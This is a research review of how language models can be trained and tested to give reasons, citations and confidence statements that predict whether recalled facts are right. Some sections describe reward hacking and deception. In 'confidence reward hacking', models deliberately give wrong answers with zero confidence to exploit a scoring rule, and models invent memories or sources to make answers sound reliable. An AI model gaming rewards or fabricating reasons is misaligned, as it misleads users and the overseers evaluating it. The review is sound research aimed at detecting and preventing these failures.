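A limited search of recent preprints found no study that tests whether remember/know reports or free-text reasons for trained facts predict accuracy after controlling for log-probability, though three studies come close.

*Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks models about past events that people had bet on in prediction markets. The prompt tells the model to say whether it remembers the event and, if so, to give details that could come only from memory, such as the final score. The model also gives a probability for each outcome. This is the closest thing to a remember/know report on trained facts, and one could compare remembered and unremembered events to which the model gave equal probabilities. But the prompt also tells the model to use any memory when it sets the probabilities, so they already include some of what the report would add. A separate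 log-probability would be a better baseline.

Gor and colleagues found that quiz answers were more likely to be right when the certainty of the explanation's wording matched the agent's numerical confidence. Combining the two may therefore help predict accuracy, but a feature that predicts correctness on its own may not do so among answers with equal confidence.

*Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the words in a model's reasoning to predict the probability of its chosen answer and, in a separate regression, whether that answer is correct. Testing whether the words add to what the probability shows would require one regression that predicts correctness from both.

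That regression could take the form

log-odds(right) = *a* + *f*(log-probability) + *g*(verbal confidence) + *h*(fame) + *c* × reason

The functions *f*, *g* and *h* should be flexible curves, because a straight line could miss some of the information in a score, and the analysis would then attribute that information to the reason. The measure of the reason could be a yes-or-no variable, such as whether the output includes a claim to remember learning the fact, a score from a classifier trained on the wording of explanations, or the share of cited details that pass a check.

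The coefficient *c* measures what the stated reason adds. If the reason is a yes-or-no signal, then among answers with the same confidence and fame, the odds of being right are *e*ᶜ times as high for answers with the signal as for those without it. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 answers, a regression on sources alone would give a factor of 2.67, and adding whether each fact was well known would reduce it to 1.

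The experiment could run as follows:

1. A model answers several thousand factual questions in its own words, without search, and the researchers record the log-probabilities.
2. In separate conversations, the model sees each answer and either rates its confidence or says whether it remembers the fact, names a source and explains the answer. Asking afterwards ensures that the reason cannot change the answer.
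3. The researchers fit the regression with and without the reason on some of the questions, and compare the two versions' predictions on the rest using AUROC and a proper scoring rule.

The last step should split the data by question. If different answers to the same question appeared on both sides of the split, a classifier could learn which subjects the model gets wrong instead of which reasons accompany errors.

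A second confidence rating from a reworded prompt would be an important control, because averaging two noisy ratings can also improve predictions of accuracy. Stated reasons should count as adding information only if they improve predictions more than the second rating does.

The test needs a manageable number of answers. Suppose that, among answers with equal confidence scores, 80% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones come with a claim to remember the fact. About 290 right and 290 wrong answers would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 80% and 75%, the test would need about 1,100 of each.

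Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question would be a stricter test but would take more computation. In Cacioli's study, which collected ten answers per question, only 15% of the questions had both right and wrong answers. A model with similarly stable errors would need to answer about 6,700 questions ten times each to yield 1,000 questions with both.

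## Teaching a model to remember its sources

Ordinary training leaves out information about sources. Researchers can supply it by labelling every document in a training set and then teaching the model to cite the labels. Because they know which document holds each fact, they can check the citation as well as the answer.

### Labels in the training text

Khalifa and colleagues call their version "source-aware training". After a model's ordinary training, they train it further on new documents, each with an identifier inserted in the text. They then train it to answer questions about some of these documents and give the right identifier after each answer.

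To rule out earlier knowledge, they built 100,000 short documents from biographies of invented people. Each document mixed facts about two to four people, and each fact appeared in only one document. One document said that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and also covered people named Brown, Goodwin and Austin. Its identifier was "bro-goo-aus-joh", from the first three letters of each surname. When asked where Lora Johnston works, the model should answer "Microsoft Teams" and give that identifier.

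The model, TinyLlama, has 1.1 billion parameters. It practised citing only half of the documents, and the main test used 20,000 questions about the other half. It had read those documents with their identifiers but had never practised citing them. The result depended heavily on where the identifiers had appeared:

| Position of the identifier | Could the model cite documents it had not practised on? |
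|---|---|
| Before the document | Poorly |
| After the document | Poorly |
| After every sentence | Yes |
| After the document, with the model writing out the rest of the document before citing it | Yes |

If a document's identifier appears only at the end, the model learns to produce it after reading the whole document. A question, however, supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence links it to each fact separately, but this made the training text about 80% longer and did the most harm to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Having the model write out the rest of the document before giving the identifier avoids the repetition but makes each answer longer.

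With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly, compared with 80.9% after training without identifiers. Its first-choice citation was right for 47.3% of the correct answers. The model could not have reached this rate by guessing from the surname in the question. There were 557 surnames and about three people per document, so a typical surname appeared in over 500 documents, and such a guess would be right less than 1% of the time.

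The model also had to be trained on each document in several forms, which Khalifa and colleagues created by shuffling its sentences. Copying the facts into other documents improved the answers but not the citations. A model can therefore learn a fact well without learning where it came from. Results with random eight-digit identifiers were similar. The share of correct answers rose to 95.9%, but only 39.8% of those had the right citation.

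### Exercises that link facts to titles

Real documents are longer than these biographies, and they overlap and state facts in many ways. *CitePretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested citation on Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of invented documents. It used titles as identifiers because models learn them much more easily than numerical codes. In a small test with scientific papers, a model given a paper's text picked the right title 53.3% of the time and the right numerical code 2.0% of the time.

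Their baseline, passive indexing, adds the title after each stretch of a document and leaves the model to learn the connection. Active indexing adds exercises written by another language model, which work in two directions:

- Source to fact: the exercise names a document and asks about something in it. One asks how a television series relates to Jack Arnold's career, according to the document "Jack Arnold (director)".
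- Fact to source: the exercise asks a question that requires passages from two to four documents, and the model answer cites a title for every claim.

Together, these exercises were about seven times as long as the original documents. Some contain errors. The answer to the Jack Arnold exercise dates the series *Alias Smith and Jones* to the 1950s, but it ran from 1971 to 1973. An exercise like this teaches a model to attach a real title to a false statement.

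The main results are for Qwen-2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Citation precision is the share of citations that match the correct document or, for the longer answers about Wikipedia and web pages, that support the claim. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the percentages were:

| Documents | Answer score, passive → active | Citation precision, no indexing | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
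| Wikipedia | 21.5 → 27.6 | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 |
| Web pages | 14.5 → 17.6 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 |
| Scientific papers | 65.7 → 66.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 |
| Invented documents | 24.8 → 31.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 |

The largest gain for the Qwen models was 30.2 points, on scientific papers, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 35.7 points on the same task. About two-thirds of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's citations to papers were still wrong. Its answers to those questions barely improved, so most of the gain came from learning to cite rather than from remembering more.

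The shared-memory view predicts that skill at citing will carry over to documents the model never saw labelled. The model without indexing partly tests this, because it had practised citing but had not read the labelled documents. It did fairly well on Wikipedia, where the title usually names the subject of the question. On scientific papers it did no better than on invented documents, which it had never seen. This result fits the composition view better, although the model's original training may have included few of those papers.

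The software also restricted every citation to a list of known titles by letting the model choose only words that continued a title on the list. Khalifa and colleagues restricted their identifiers in the same way. The restriction made fabricated citations, which are common in ordinary models, impossible, so their absence is no evidence that the training taught the model not to invent sources. It also removed a useful warning, because a model with no idea of the source had to name a real document, when it might otherwise have invented a title that a reader could look up and fail to find. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 answered more accurately than the Qwen models but cited less reliably. The comparison is uneven because they could not restrict GPT-4.1 to the list.

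### Whether the right source comes with the right answer

The shared-memory view also predicts that answers will be right more often when the citation is right. A full test needs a table showing how often answers are right when the citation is right and when it is wrong, and neither study reports one.

Khalifa and colleagues scored citations only for correct answers. With repeated identifiers, 42.0% of all test questions had a right answer with a right citation (0.888 × 0.473), and 46.8% had a right answer with a wrong one. The other 11.2% had wrong answers, so their citations weren't scored. Accuracy among answers with right citations could therefore be anywhere from 79%, if all the wrong answers cited the right document, to 100%, if none did. Overall accuracy was 88.8%, so the published figures don't show whether answers with right citations are more or less accurate than average.

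Huang and colleagues come closer to measuring how often an answer with the right citation is correct. Their best 7-billion-parameter model trained on RepliQA gave a right citation with a wrong answer in 6.2% of cases. They report a citation precision of 46.7% for training on RepliQA alone. If both figures describe the same model and each answer has one citation, the citation and the answer were both right in 40.5% of cases (46.7 − 6.2), and answers with the right citation were correct 87% of the time (40.5 / 46.7).

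The likelihood ratio depends on how many answers were right overall:

| Assumed share of answers right | Right answers with the right citation | Wrong answers with the right citation | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81% | 12% | 6.5 |
| 60% | 68% | 16% | 4.4 |
| 70% | 58% | 21% | 2.8 |

If correct citations were unrelated to correct answers, about 87% of all answers would have to be correct. That is unlikely, since the five models trained on the full collection with active indexing scored between 24.5% and 37.0% on RepliQA. Correct citations and correct answers are therefore probably strongly linked, but this may be partly because some documents are easier to learn than others.

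Another of their experiments holds the question constant. They gave models trained on RepliQA different amounts of information and measured how often each model's first choice of title was right:

| What the model saw | Passive | Passive, more repetition | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| The question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
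| The question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

With active indexing, replacing the model's own answer with the correct one raised the share of correct titles by 12.2 points. The questions were the same, so difficulty cannot explain the gain. The gain was probably larger on questions the model got wrong, because a correct answer would change little where the model was already right. If the model got half the questions wrong and the whole gain came from those, the gain on them would be about 24 points. This is some of the best evidence that a true answer helps a model find its source. The correct answers may also have helped because their wording was closer to the documents'.

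A correct citation is weaker evidence of a correct answer when the question gives away the article's title, because the model could identify the right Wikipedia page without knowing the answer. In a preliminary test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model without indexing got 34.7% of the answers right but 59.6% of the citations. If it gave one citation per answer, at least 24.9% of its answers were wrong but cited the right article, and at most 58% of the answers with the right citation were correct.

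A model can also answer correctly while citing a wrong but related source. One model correctly gave 19 May 2023 as the date of the last game in Copenhagen's basketball season, but cited Wikipedia's article on Copenhagen. The correct source was an invented document about intramural sports in the city.

These figures all depend on an answer key that identifies the correct document. A reader sees only a plausible title, which every answer includes. The probability the model gave its chosen title might be more useful, since it could be low when the model was guessing, but it would still have to provide information beyond the model's confidence in the answer.

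### Checking a claimed source from outside

An outside check searches the training documents for the source of an answer without relying on what the model cites. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test for such searches in *DataDignity*. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about invented subjects, trained nine open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on them, and asked the models short questions that were not in the training text. A search program then ranked the articles by how likely each was to support the model's answer.

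Ordinary text search looks for similar wording, so it can easily pick an article on the right subject that doesn't contain the fact. To test for this, Li and colleagues wrote "anti-documents", which keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but remove or alter the facts needed for the answer. They also trained their own ranking program, partly by having it tell real sources from anti-documents, and tested it on articles it had not trained on. It used the text, the target model's internal activations, or both. The table shows how often a valid source was among the first ten results, averaged over the nine models:

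| How they asked the question | Best of 11 text searches | Trained ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly | 55.7% | 77.2% |
| Within a role-play | 42.9% | 62.5% |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7% | 59.2% |
| With many words replaced | 39.1% | 44.4% |
| Indirectly | 12.0% | 17.7% |
| Average | 37.3% | 52.2% |

Someone could check a citation by seeing whether the cited document is among the ten results. For plain questions, a correct source would pass about 77% of the time, while an article picked at random from the 3,537 would pass about 0.3% of the time. But models don't choose wrong sources at random. When a model trained by Huang and colleagues answered a question about Boston's digital divide, it cited a document about technology in smart cities that did not support the answer. A search program could easily rank that document highly too, for the same reason the model chose it. Li and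 colleagues did not ask their models for sources, so their results don't show how often the check would catch such a mistake.

Passing the check may also be weak evidence that the answer is true. On plain questions, the trained ranker's success rate was between 76.5% and 78.2% for all nine models, although the models varied greatly in size and probably in accuracy. This suggests that the ranker relied mostly on the question, which was the same for every model. If so, it could find the right article even when the answer was wrong. Someone would still have to read the article to see whether it supports the model's answer.

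### Documents that state a fact and documents that taught it

Li and colleagues warn that a document's high rank is evidence that it supports an answer but doesn't prove that it caused the answer. The same caution applies to trained citations. A Qwen model probably knew a lot about Richard III before Huang and colleagues trained it on a labelled article about him. If it later cites that article, the citation may be correct even though the model learned the fact elsewhere. Using invented documents mostly avoids this problem, but active indexing partly reintroduces it, because the model may have learned a fact from an exercise rather than from the document.

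Models that cite passages accurately can still attach citations to answers from memory. The four larger models that Abbas and colleagues tested did so readily, but when they did use the passages, 85.7–99.5% of their citations pointed to a passage containing the stated value.

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared passages that state a fact with passages that influence a model to predict it. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens of web text and traced thousands of its factual predictions back to passages in that text. They used BM25, which retrieves passages that share words with the fact, and their own method, TrackStar, which retrieves passages that would change the model's weights in a similar way to training on the fact itself. To measure a passage's influence, they trained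 the finished model on it for one more step and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the fact, but the passages TrackStar found had more influence on the model. Many of TrackStar's passages also stated the fact, while others only strengthened general expectations about names or types of relationship. For example, a model might correctly guess a person's nationality partly because it has seen many people with similar names. The passages that influenced the model and those that stated the fact overlapped more as models grew and trained on more text, so larger models may be easier to trace. The extra training step is an imperfect measure of what originally taught the model the fact, because a passage the model has already learned well may have little further effect.

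TrackStar belongs to a family of methods called influence functions, which estimate how a model's prediction would change if one training example had been missing. For a training example *z* and a question *q*, the basic formula is

influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the model's error on a piece of text, and ∇L describes how that error changes with each weight. H⁻¹ corrects for the curvature of the error, which makes some weight changes matter more than others. The score is high when learning *z* would also reduce the error on *q*, whether or not *z* states the answer.

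The direct way to find out is to train the model again without the document, which costs too much for large models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small GPT-2-type models. They trained one model on all the text and another without the sentences containing a particular fact or grammatical pattern. When the first model had learned something the second had not, they tested whether influence functions picked out the removed sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the fact or pattern. They also cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

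There may be no single document that passes the retraining test for a fact as widely repeated as Oasis's first gig, because a model trained without the band's Wikipedia article would almost certainly still recall the fact.

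## Rewarding informative reasons without rewarding pretence

Labelled documents can teach a model to cite the documents it trained on. A broader aim is to train a model to give reasons that help a reader judge whether any recalled fact is accurate. Developers usually shape such behaviour with reinforcement learning. A program scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but deciding what to score is hard.

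Suppose a developer gives a small bonus to every answer that names a source. The model isn't penalized for naming a source, so training pushes it to name one every time. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the likelihood ratio for a named source would fall from 1.33 to 1. Giving the bonus only to right answers doesn't fix this, because the model still isn't penalized for attaching a source to a wrong one.

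The reward has to penalize naming a source when the answer is wrong. If a sourced right answer earns 1 extra point and a sourced wrong answer loses 3, naming a source raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Sources would then help separate right answers from wrong ones again, but only by showing whether the model's estimate is above or below 75%. A confidence score would give the same information more precisely. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is right can therefore make reasons predict accuracy without making them add anything to a confidence score.

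### Scoring a stated probability

For numbers, proper scoring rules solve the problem of inflated claims. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about a question, answer it, write a short analysis of its uncertainty and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their reward was

reward = correct − (*q* − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward is

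*p*[1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*)*q*² = 2*pq* − *q*²

The average reward is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². If the model has a 70% chance of being right, it gets an average reward of 0.49 for stating 0.7 and 0.40 for stating 1. Ordinary training, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, would give an average of 0.70 whatever confidence the model stated. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right.

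The researchers trained the model on a version of HotpotQA, in which it answers questions from supplied paragraphs, some of which lack the information needed. They also tested it on six other sets of questions:

| | HotpotQA: AUROC | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other sets: AUROC | Other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
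| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Average token probability | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |

The last two rows show other ways to score the answers from the model trained only for correctness. Training for confidence hardly affected accuracy on HotpotQA (62.1%, compared with 63.0%). Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the trained confidence did on that set, but the trained confidence was clearly better on the other six. Those six include TriviaQA and SimpleQA, which test recall, but also mathematics and common-sense questions, so the averages are only a rough guide to recalled facts.

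In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) used the same reward on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors they classed as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

Other researchers reached this reward by starting from the user's tolerance for mistakes. Kalai and colleagues had proposed telling a model how heavily mistakes would be penalised. For example, a prompt might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 3. For a confidence threshold *t*, the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*), so answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on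 mathematics problems with a random threshold in each prompt. The method failed because the model's refusals barely responded to the threshold, and it refused too often even when mistakes carried no penalty.

They then had the model state a confidence *q* instead, and calculated its score at each threshold if software withheld every answer whose confidence was below that threshold. They rescaled the points to keep the penalty finite and averaged the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is 2*q* − *q*² for a right answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, which is exactly the reward that Damani and colleagues used. A model that maximises this reward therefore does the best it can for a mixture of users, from those who will accept any guess to those who want near certainty.

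### When a wrong answer pays

Being proper isn't enough to make a scoring rule safe. A logarithmic rule is also proper. Combined with a point for correctness, it pays 1 + ln *q* for a right answer and ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right and honestly says so. Its average reward is

0.5 × (1 − 0.69) + 0.5 × (−0.69) = −0.19

If a model deliberately gives a wrong answer with zero confidence, it scores ln 1 = 0. When its chance of being right is below about 65%, this is a higher expected score than it would get by answering honestly.

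Damani and colleagues recognised this danger. They proved that a reward avoids it if the scoring rule is bounded and the bonus for correctness is large enough, but they did not see it happen on real questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did, and they call it confidence reward hacking. They set three conditions for a reward that prevents it:

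- Higher confidence earns more when the answer is right and less when it is wrong.
- Stating the true probability gives the best average reward.
- The average reward for an honest statement rises with the chance of being right.

A reward that meets the first two conditions also meets the third exactly when, at zero confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The logarithmic rule fails this check because it gives a right answer with almost no confidence an enormous penalty and a wrong one none. Doubling the weight on squared error also fails, since a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1.

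| Reward | Honest attempt at 50% | Deliberate error at zero confidence | When the deliberate error pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus squared error | 0.25 | 0 | Never |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 0 | 0 | Below 50% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.19 | 0 | Below 65% |
| Minus squared error, with no point for correctness | −0.25 | 0 | Whenever the model is less than certain |

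Tan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with each kind of reward. On a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs removed, its accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

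The losses were proportionally largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts, because the chance of being right falls below the break-even point most often on those questions. Sometimes the model replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When correctness earned no point, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

A flawed reward doesn't always produce the hack. Doubling the squared error changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost zero on another. Shrinking the logarithmic term to about a fifth of its size left accuracy close to normal in these tests. *Rewarding Doubt* (2026) also bases its reward on the logarithmic rule. Tan and colleagues describe this reward as clipped, which limits the largest penalties, but note that it treats accuracy as secondary.

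Calibration figures can't reveal this hack, because a model that answers "Unknown" to everything with a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated. To detect it, evaluators have to compare the model's accuracy with that of a model trained for correctness alone.

### Why reasons are harder to score

A stated probability is a single claim, and an answer key is enough to test it over many questions. The reason "I know this from the band's Wikipedia article" contains at least three claims: that the article exists, that it contains the fact, and that the model learned the fact there. The answer key doesn't cover any of these, and the third may have no single right answer if the fact is widely repeated.

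Many different reasons can also convey the same probability. Suppose a reward depends only on how well readers can judge an answer's accuracy from the reason beside it. A model could write "I read this in a magazine" whenever it had a 90% chance of being right and "a friend told me" whenever it had a 50% chance. Once readers had learned the pattern, their estimates would be accurate and the model would earn the full reward, even though neither event had happened. Proper scoring rules penalise inaccurate probabilities, so they would not penalise invented reasons that convey accurate ones.

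Damani and colleagues' model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states a confidence, but the reward depends only on the answer and the stated confidence. Training will favour analyses that lead to better confidence estimates. These analyses may often be sensible, but the reward doesn't require them to be true.

Guo and colleagues tried a signal partway between a number and a reason. They trained a model to write a marker, the word "uncertain" in angle brackets, whenever its reasoning reached a doubtful point. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 with the marker and lost 2 without it. On these terms the marker pays when the chance of being right is below 57%:

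3.5*p* > 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*), so *p* < 0.57

After training, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7% across six sets of factual questions. Accuracy also rose, from 17.7% to 28.5%, but some of that gain may come from better formatting, since the model ended only 58.9% of its responses with the required answer line before training and almost all of them afterwards. The marker shows where in the reasoning the doubt arose, which a final confidence score can't do. Software can use it to start a search before the model answers. For a reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right, the marker is a coarse confidence score.

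### Checking the cited source

The most direct way to discourage invented sources is to look up the sources a model cites and reward those that pass the check. Unlike the rewards discussed so far, this one depends on something other than whether the answer is right, so it could teach a model to convey information that its confidence does not.

A reward for citing works that exist would be easy to game. The model could stop citing obscure books and cite Wikipedia articles whose titles it can guess from the question, as ChatGPT could for powdery mildew. If the model had cited real works for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones before training, both figures would move towards 100%, and whether a cited work exists would no longer help separate right answers from wrong ones.

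A better check is whether the source states the answer. A wrong answer then passes only if the source contains the same error or the checker makes a mistake. But models trained with reinforcement learning often learn to exploit a checker's mistakes. The automatic check that Abbas and colleagues tested was poor at detecting a changed number in a passage, so a reward based on it would reinforce citing a document on the right subject even when the figure is wrong. The model could also avoid specifics and make claims that are easy to support, such as saying Oasis played early gigs in Manchester without naming the club.

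The penalty for a failed check also affects when the model should cite. If a supported citation earns 1 point, a failed one loses 3 and no citation earns 0, citing raises the expected score only when the chance of passing is above 75%. A model trained this way would sometimes give a right answer with no source, because it can recall a fact without recalling its source. Readers would have to learn not to count a missing source heavily against the answer. The model also needs some link between facts and documents for the reward to strengthen. Active indexing or similar training could provide that link.

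### Scoring what a reader concludes

A second approach gives the reason to a reader and scores the reader's judgment. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) starts from the observation that models make answers sound reliable with invented memories. In its examples, a model not trained with LACIE supports one trivia answer by claiming to have seen a film in the theatre, and another by claiming to remember reading about Pearl Harbor in school.

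The researchers had a model answer each of 10,000 trivia questions ten times. A second model, the listener, then judged how likely it was to accept each answer. They told the listener not to use outside knowledge of the subject, but it had difficulty doing so, so they also removed the answer from the text, leaving only the phrasing and surrounding details to judge by. Removing the answer avoids the problem with GPT-4o's ratings in the quiz tournament, which could have reflected GPT-4o's own opinion of the answer.

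The researchers ranked a right answer that the listener accepted and a wrong answer that it rejected as joint best. A right answer that it rejected came next, and a wrong answer that it accepted came last. They trained the answering model to prefer the higher-ranked response in about 14,000 pairs. For Mistral 7B, the AUROC of the listener's judgments rose from 0.54 to 0.74. Across the three untuned models they tested, the gain averaged 0.21, and the results beat training for correct answers alone by 0.13.

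Five people also judged some of Mistral's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31 of 37 | 32 of 42 | 1.1 |
| After training | 30 of 37 | 17 of 41 | 2.0 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers. This is encouraging because the model had trained only with an artificial listener, but the test was small, with five judges and about 80 answers per model. Part of the gain came from the model not answering. On the larger automatic test, the trained model gave no answer to about 25% of the questions, compared with 1% before training.

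The ranking has the same kind of flaw that Tan and colleagues found in rewards for confidence. It puts a rejected wrong answer above a rejected right one, so when a right and a wrong answer to the same question both sound doubtful, training favours the wrong one. This seems to have done little harm, since accuracy on the questions the model attempted stayed about the same.

A more basic problem is that the listener never checks the details. The trained model used more details and a more authoritative tone when it was right. In one response it correctly said that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December, stated 100% confidence, and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A reader may be right to find this convincing, but the rationale gives no grounds for the answer. The listener would accept an invented memory of a film just as readily if such memories appeared only beside right answers.

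*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) scored a reader's forecast of the answer, rather than of whether the model was right. It turned trivia questions into requests for a paragraph on the subject. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model wrote the paragraph, and a reader used it to give each possible answer a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the true answer.

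A logarithmic rule is safe here because it doesn't reward deliberate errors. If a paragraph leads the reader to put 60% on Oasis and 40% on Blur, and Oasis is right, the reward is ln 0.6 = −0.51. If a paragraph misleads the reader into putting only 1% on Oasis, the reward is −4.6, however uncertain the paragraph sounds. The model can't improve its score by giving an easy wrong answer and expressing doubt about it, because the reader always has to forecast the true answer.

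Human and simulated readers made forecasts from these paragraphs that were much better calibrated than forecasts from the paragraphs of a model trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate. The benefit carried over to science questions and to short biographies, which the model had not been trained to write. Individual statements could still be badly wrong. In a sample biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 90% confidence that he had won design awards including the Loeb Award, which is a prize for business journalism.

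One way to game this reward is to exploit the reader. For most of the training, the reader was a small model that imitated the forecasts of a larger one, and a paragraph might raise its forecasts without informing a person. Band and colleagues added a penalty for drifting far from the model's earlier style of writing:

reward = ln(reader's probability of the true answer) − β ln(probability of the text now / probability of the text before)

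A larger β allows less drift. The close match between human and simulated readers suggests that the model had not found much to exploit.

A model can also score well by being vague. Even before it was trained on the readers' forecasts, the model wrote more accurate biographies than a model trained for factual accuracy. The researchers attribute this to its tendency to make less precise claims, which are more often true but less informative.

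Band and colleagues note that reading is easy when a paragraph lists the possible answers with percentages, because the reader only has to copy them. This makes training practical, but it also lets a model earn the reward with numbers alone. The method is therefore better evidence that models can be trained to express confidence than that they can be trained to give reasons.

### Summarising the model's own disagreement

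A third approach trains the model to report uncertainty based on disagreement among its own answers. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *SaySelf*, had a model answer each of 90,000 questions 100 times and grouped similar responses. GPT-4 then compared one response from each group and wrote a first-person summary of what the model was unsure about. If most responses named Oasis and a few named Blur, for example, the summary might read "I am unsure which of these two bands played there first". The researchers trained the model to follow a single answer with such a summary and a confidence score from 1 to 10, based on how many responses were in the correct answer's group.

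These rationales are better grounded than an invented memory because they describe a pattern in the model's own answers. Xu and colleagues report that the method reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy, and that the rationales helped with calibration.

The main weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, which leaves no disagreement to summarise. Xu and colleagues also dropped every question on which none of the 100 responses was right, so the model was never trained to express doubt about the facts it most reliably got wrong. A similar filter spoiled Cacioli's first attempt to train confidence.

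The final stage of training leaves the rationale open to gaming. It uses reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = 1 − 2(correct − confidence)²

This reward scores the answer and the stated confidence but not the rationale, which could drift into stock phrases of doubt for any question that looks hard. It also fails Tan and colleagues' test, because a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 1, the same as a right answer with full confidence and more than the 0.58 average for an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success. Accuracy still held up, perhaps because training lasted only about an hour.

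Later work casts doubt on how much a written self-assessment adds. In *When Words Fall Short*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a separate estimator model to read a question and response and predict whether the answer was right. Its AUROC was 0.161 higher than that of confidence trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, and 0.078 higher on unfamiliar kinds of question. Damani and colleagues had found that trained confidence did better than a separate classifier. Xu, Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to estimators getting worse when they train for too long. On unfamiliar questions, extra training raised their estimator's average squared error from 0.184 to 0.258.

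The estimator usually did worse when the responses included a written analysis of uncertainty. The researchers suggest that the analysis adds noise and dilutes the useful signals in the original reasoning. The comparison involved two differently trained models, so the analysis may not be the only cause. Still, the result suggests that explaining doubt can fail to help a judge who is already well informed.

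They also gave the answering model a higher reward when the estimator judged its answers accurately, and retrained the estimator on fresh responses after each round. This improved AUROC by up to 0.043 over an estimator trained once. Retraining should also make the estimator harder to fool, because it can learn from tricks that worked in the previous round. But the estimator also sees the answer, so some of its success may come from its own knowledge of the subject rather than from the reasoning.

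### How far trained confidence carries over

A developer can train a model on only some subjects, so the skill has to carry over to others. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained GPT-4.1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on trivia, school mathematics and academic multiple-choice questions. For each question, they sampled several answers, measured how often the most common one appeared, and converted that share into the accuracy such answers usually had. The models learned to state that accuracy.

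GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on new questions of the same kind rose from 0.75 to 0.83 for trivia and from 0.53 to 0.76 for mathematics after separate training on each subject. Its accuracy barely changed, so better answers don't explain the gain.

The researchers also trained versions of the model on a different task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. They then tested all the versions on how well they rated their confidence in single answers about unfamiliar subjects. The AUROCs were:

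| | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

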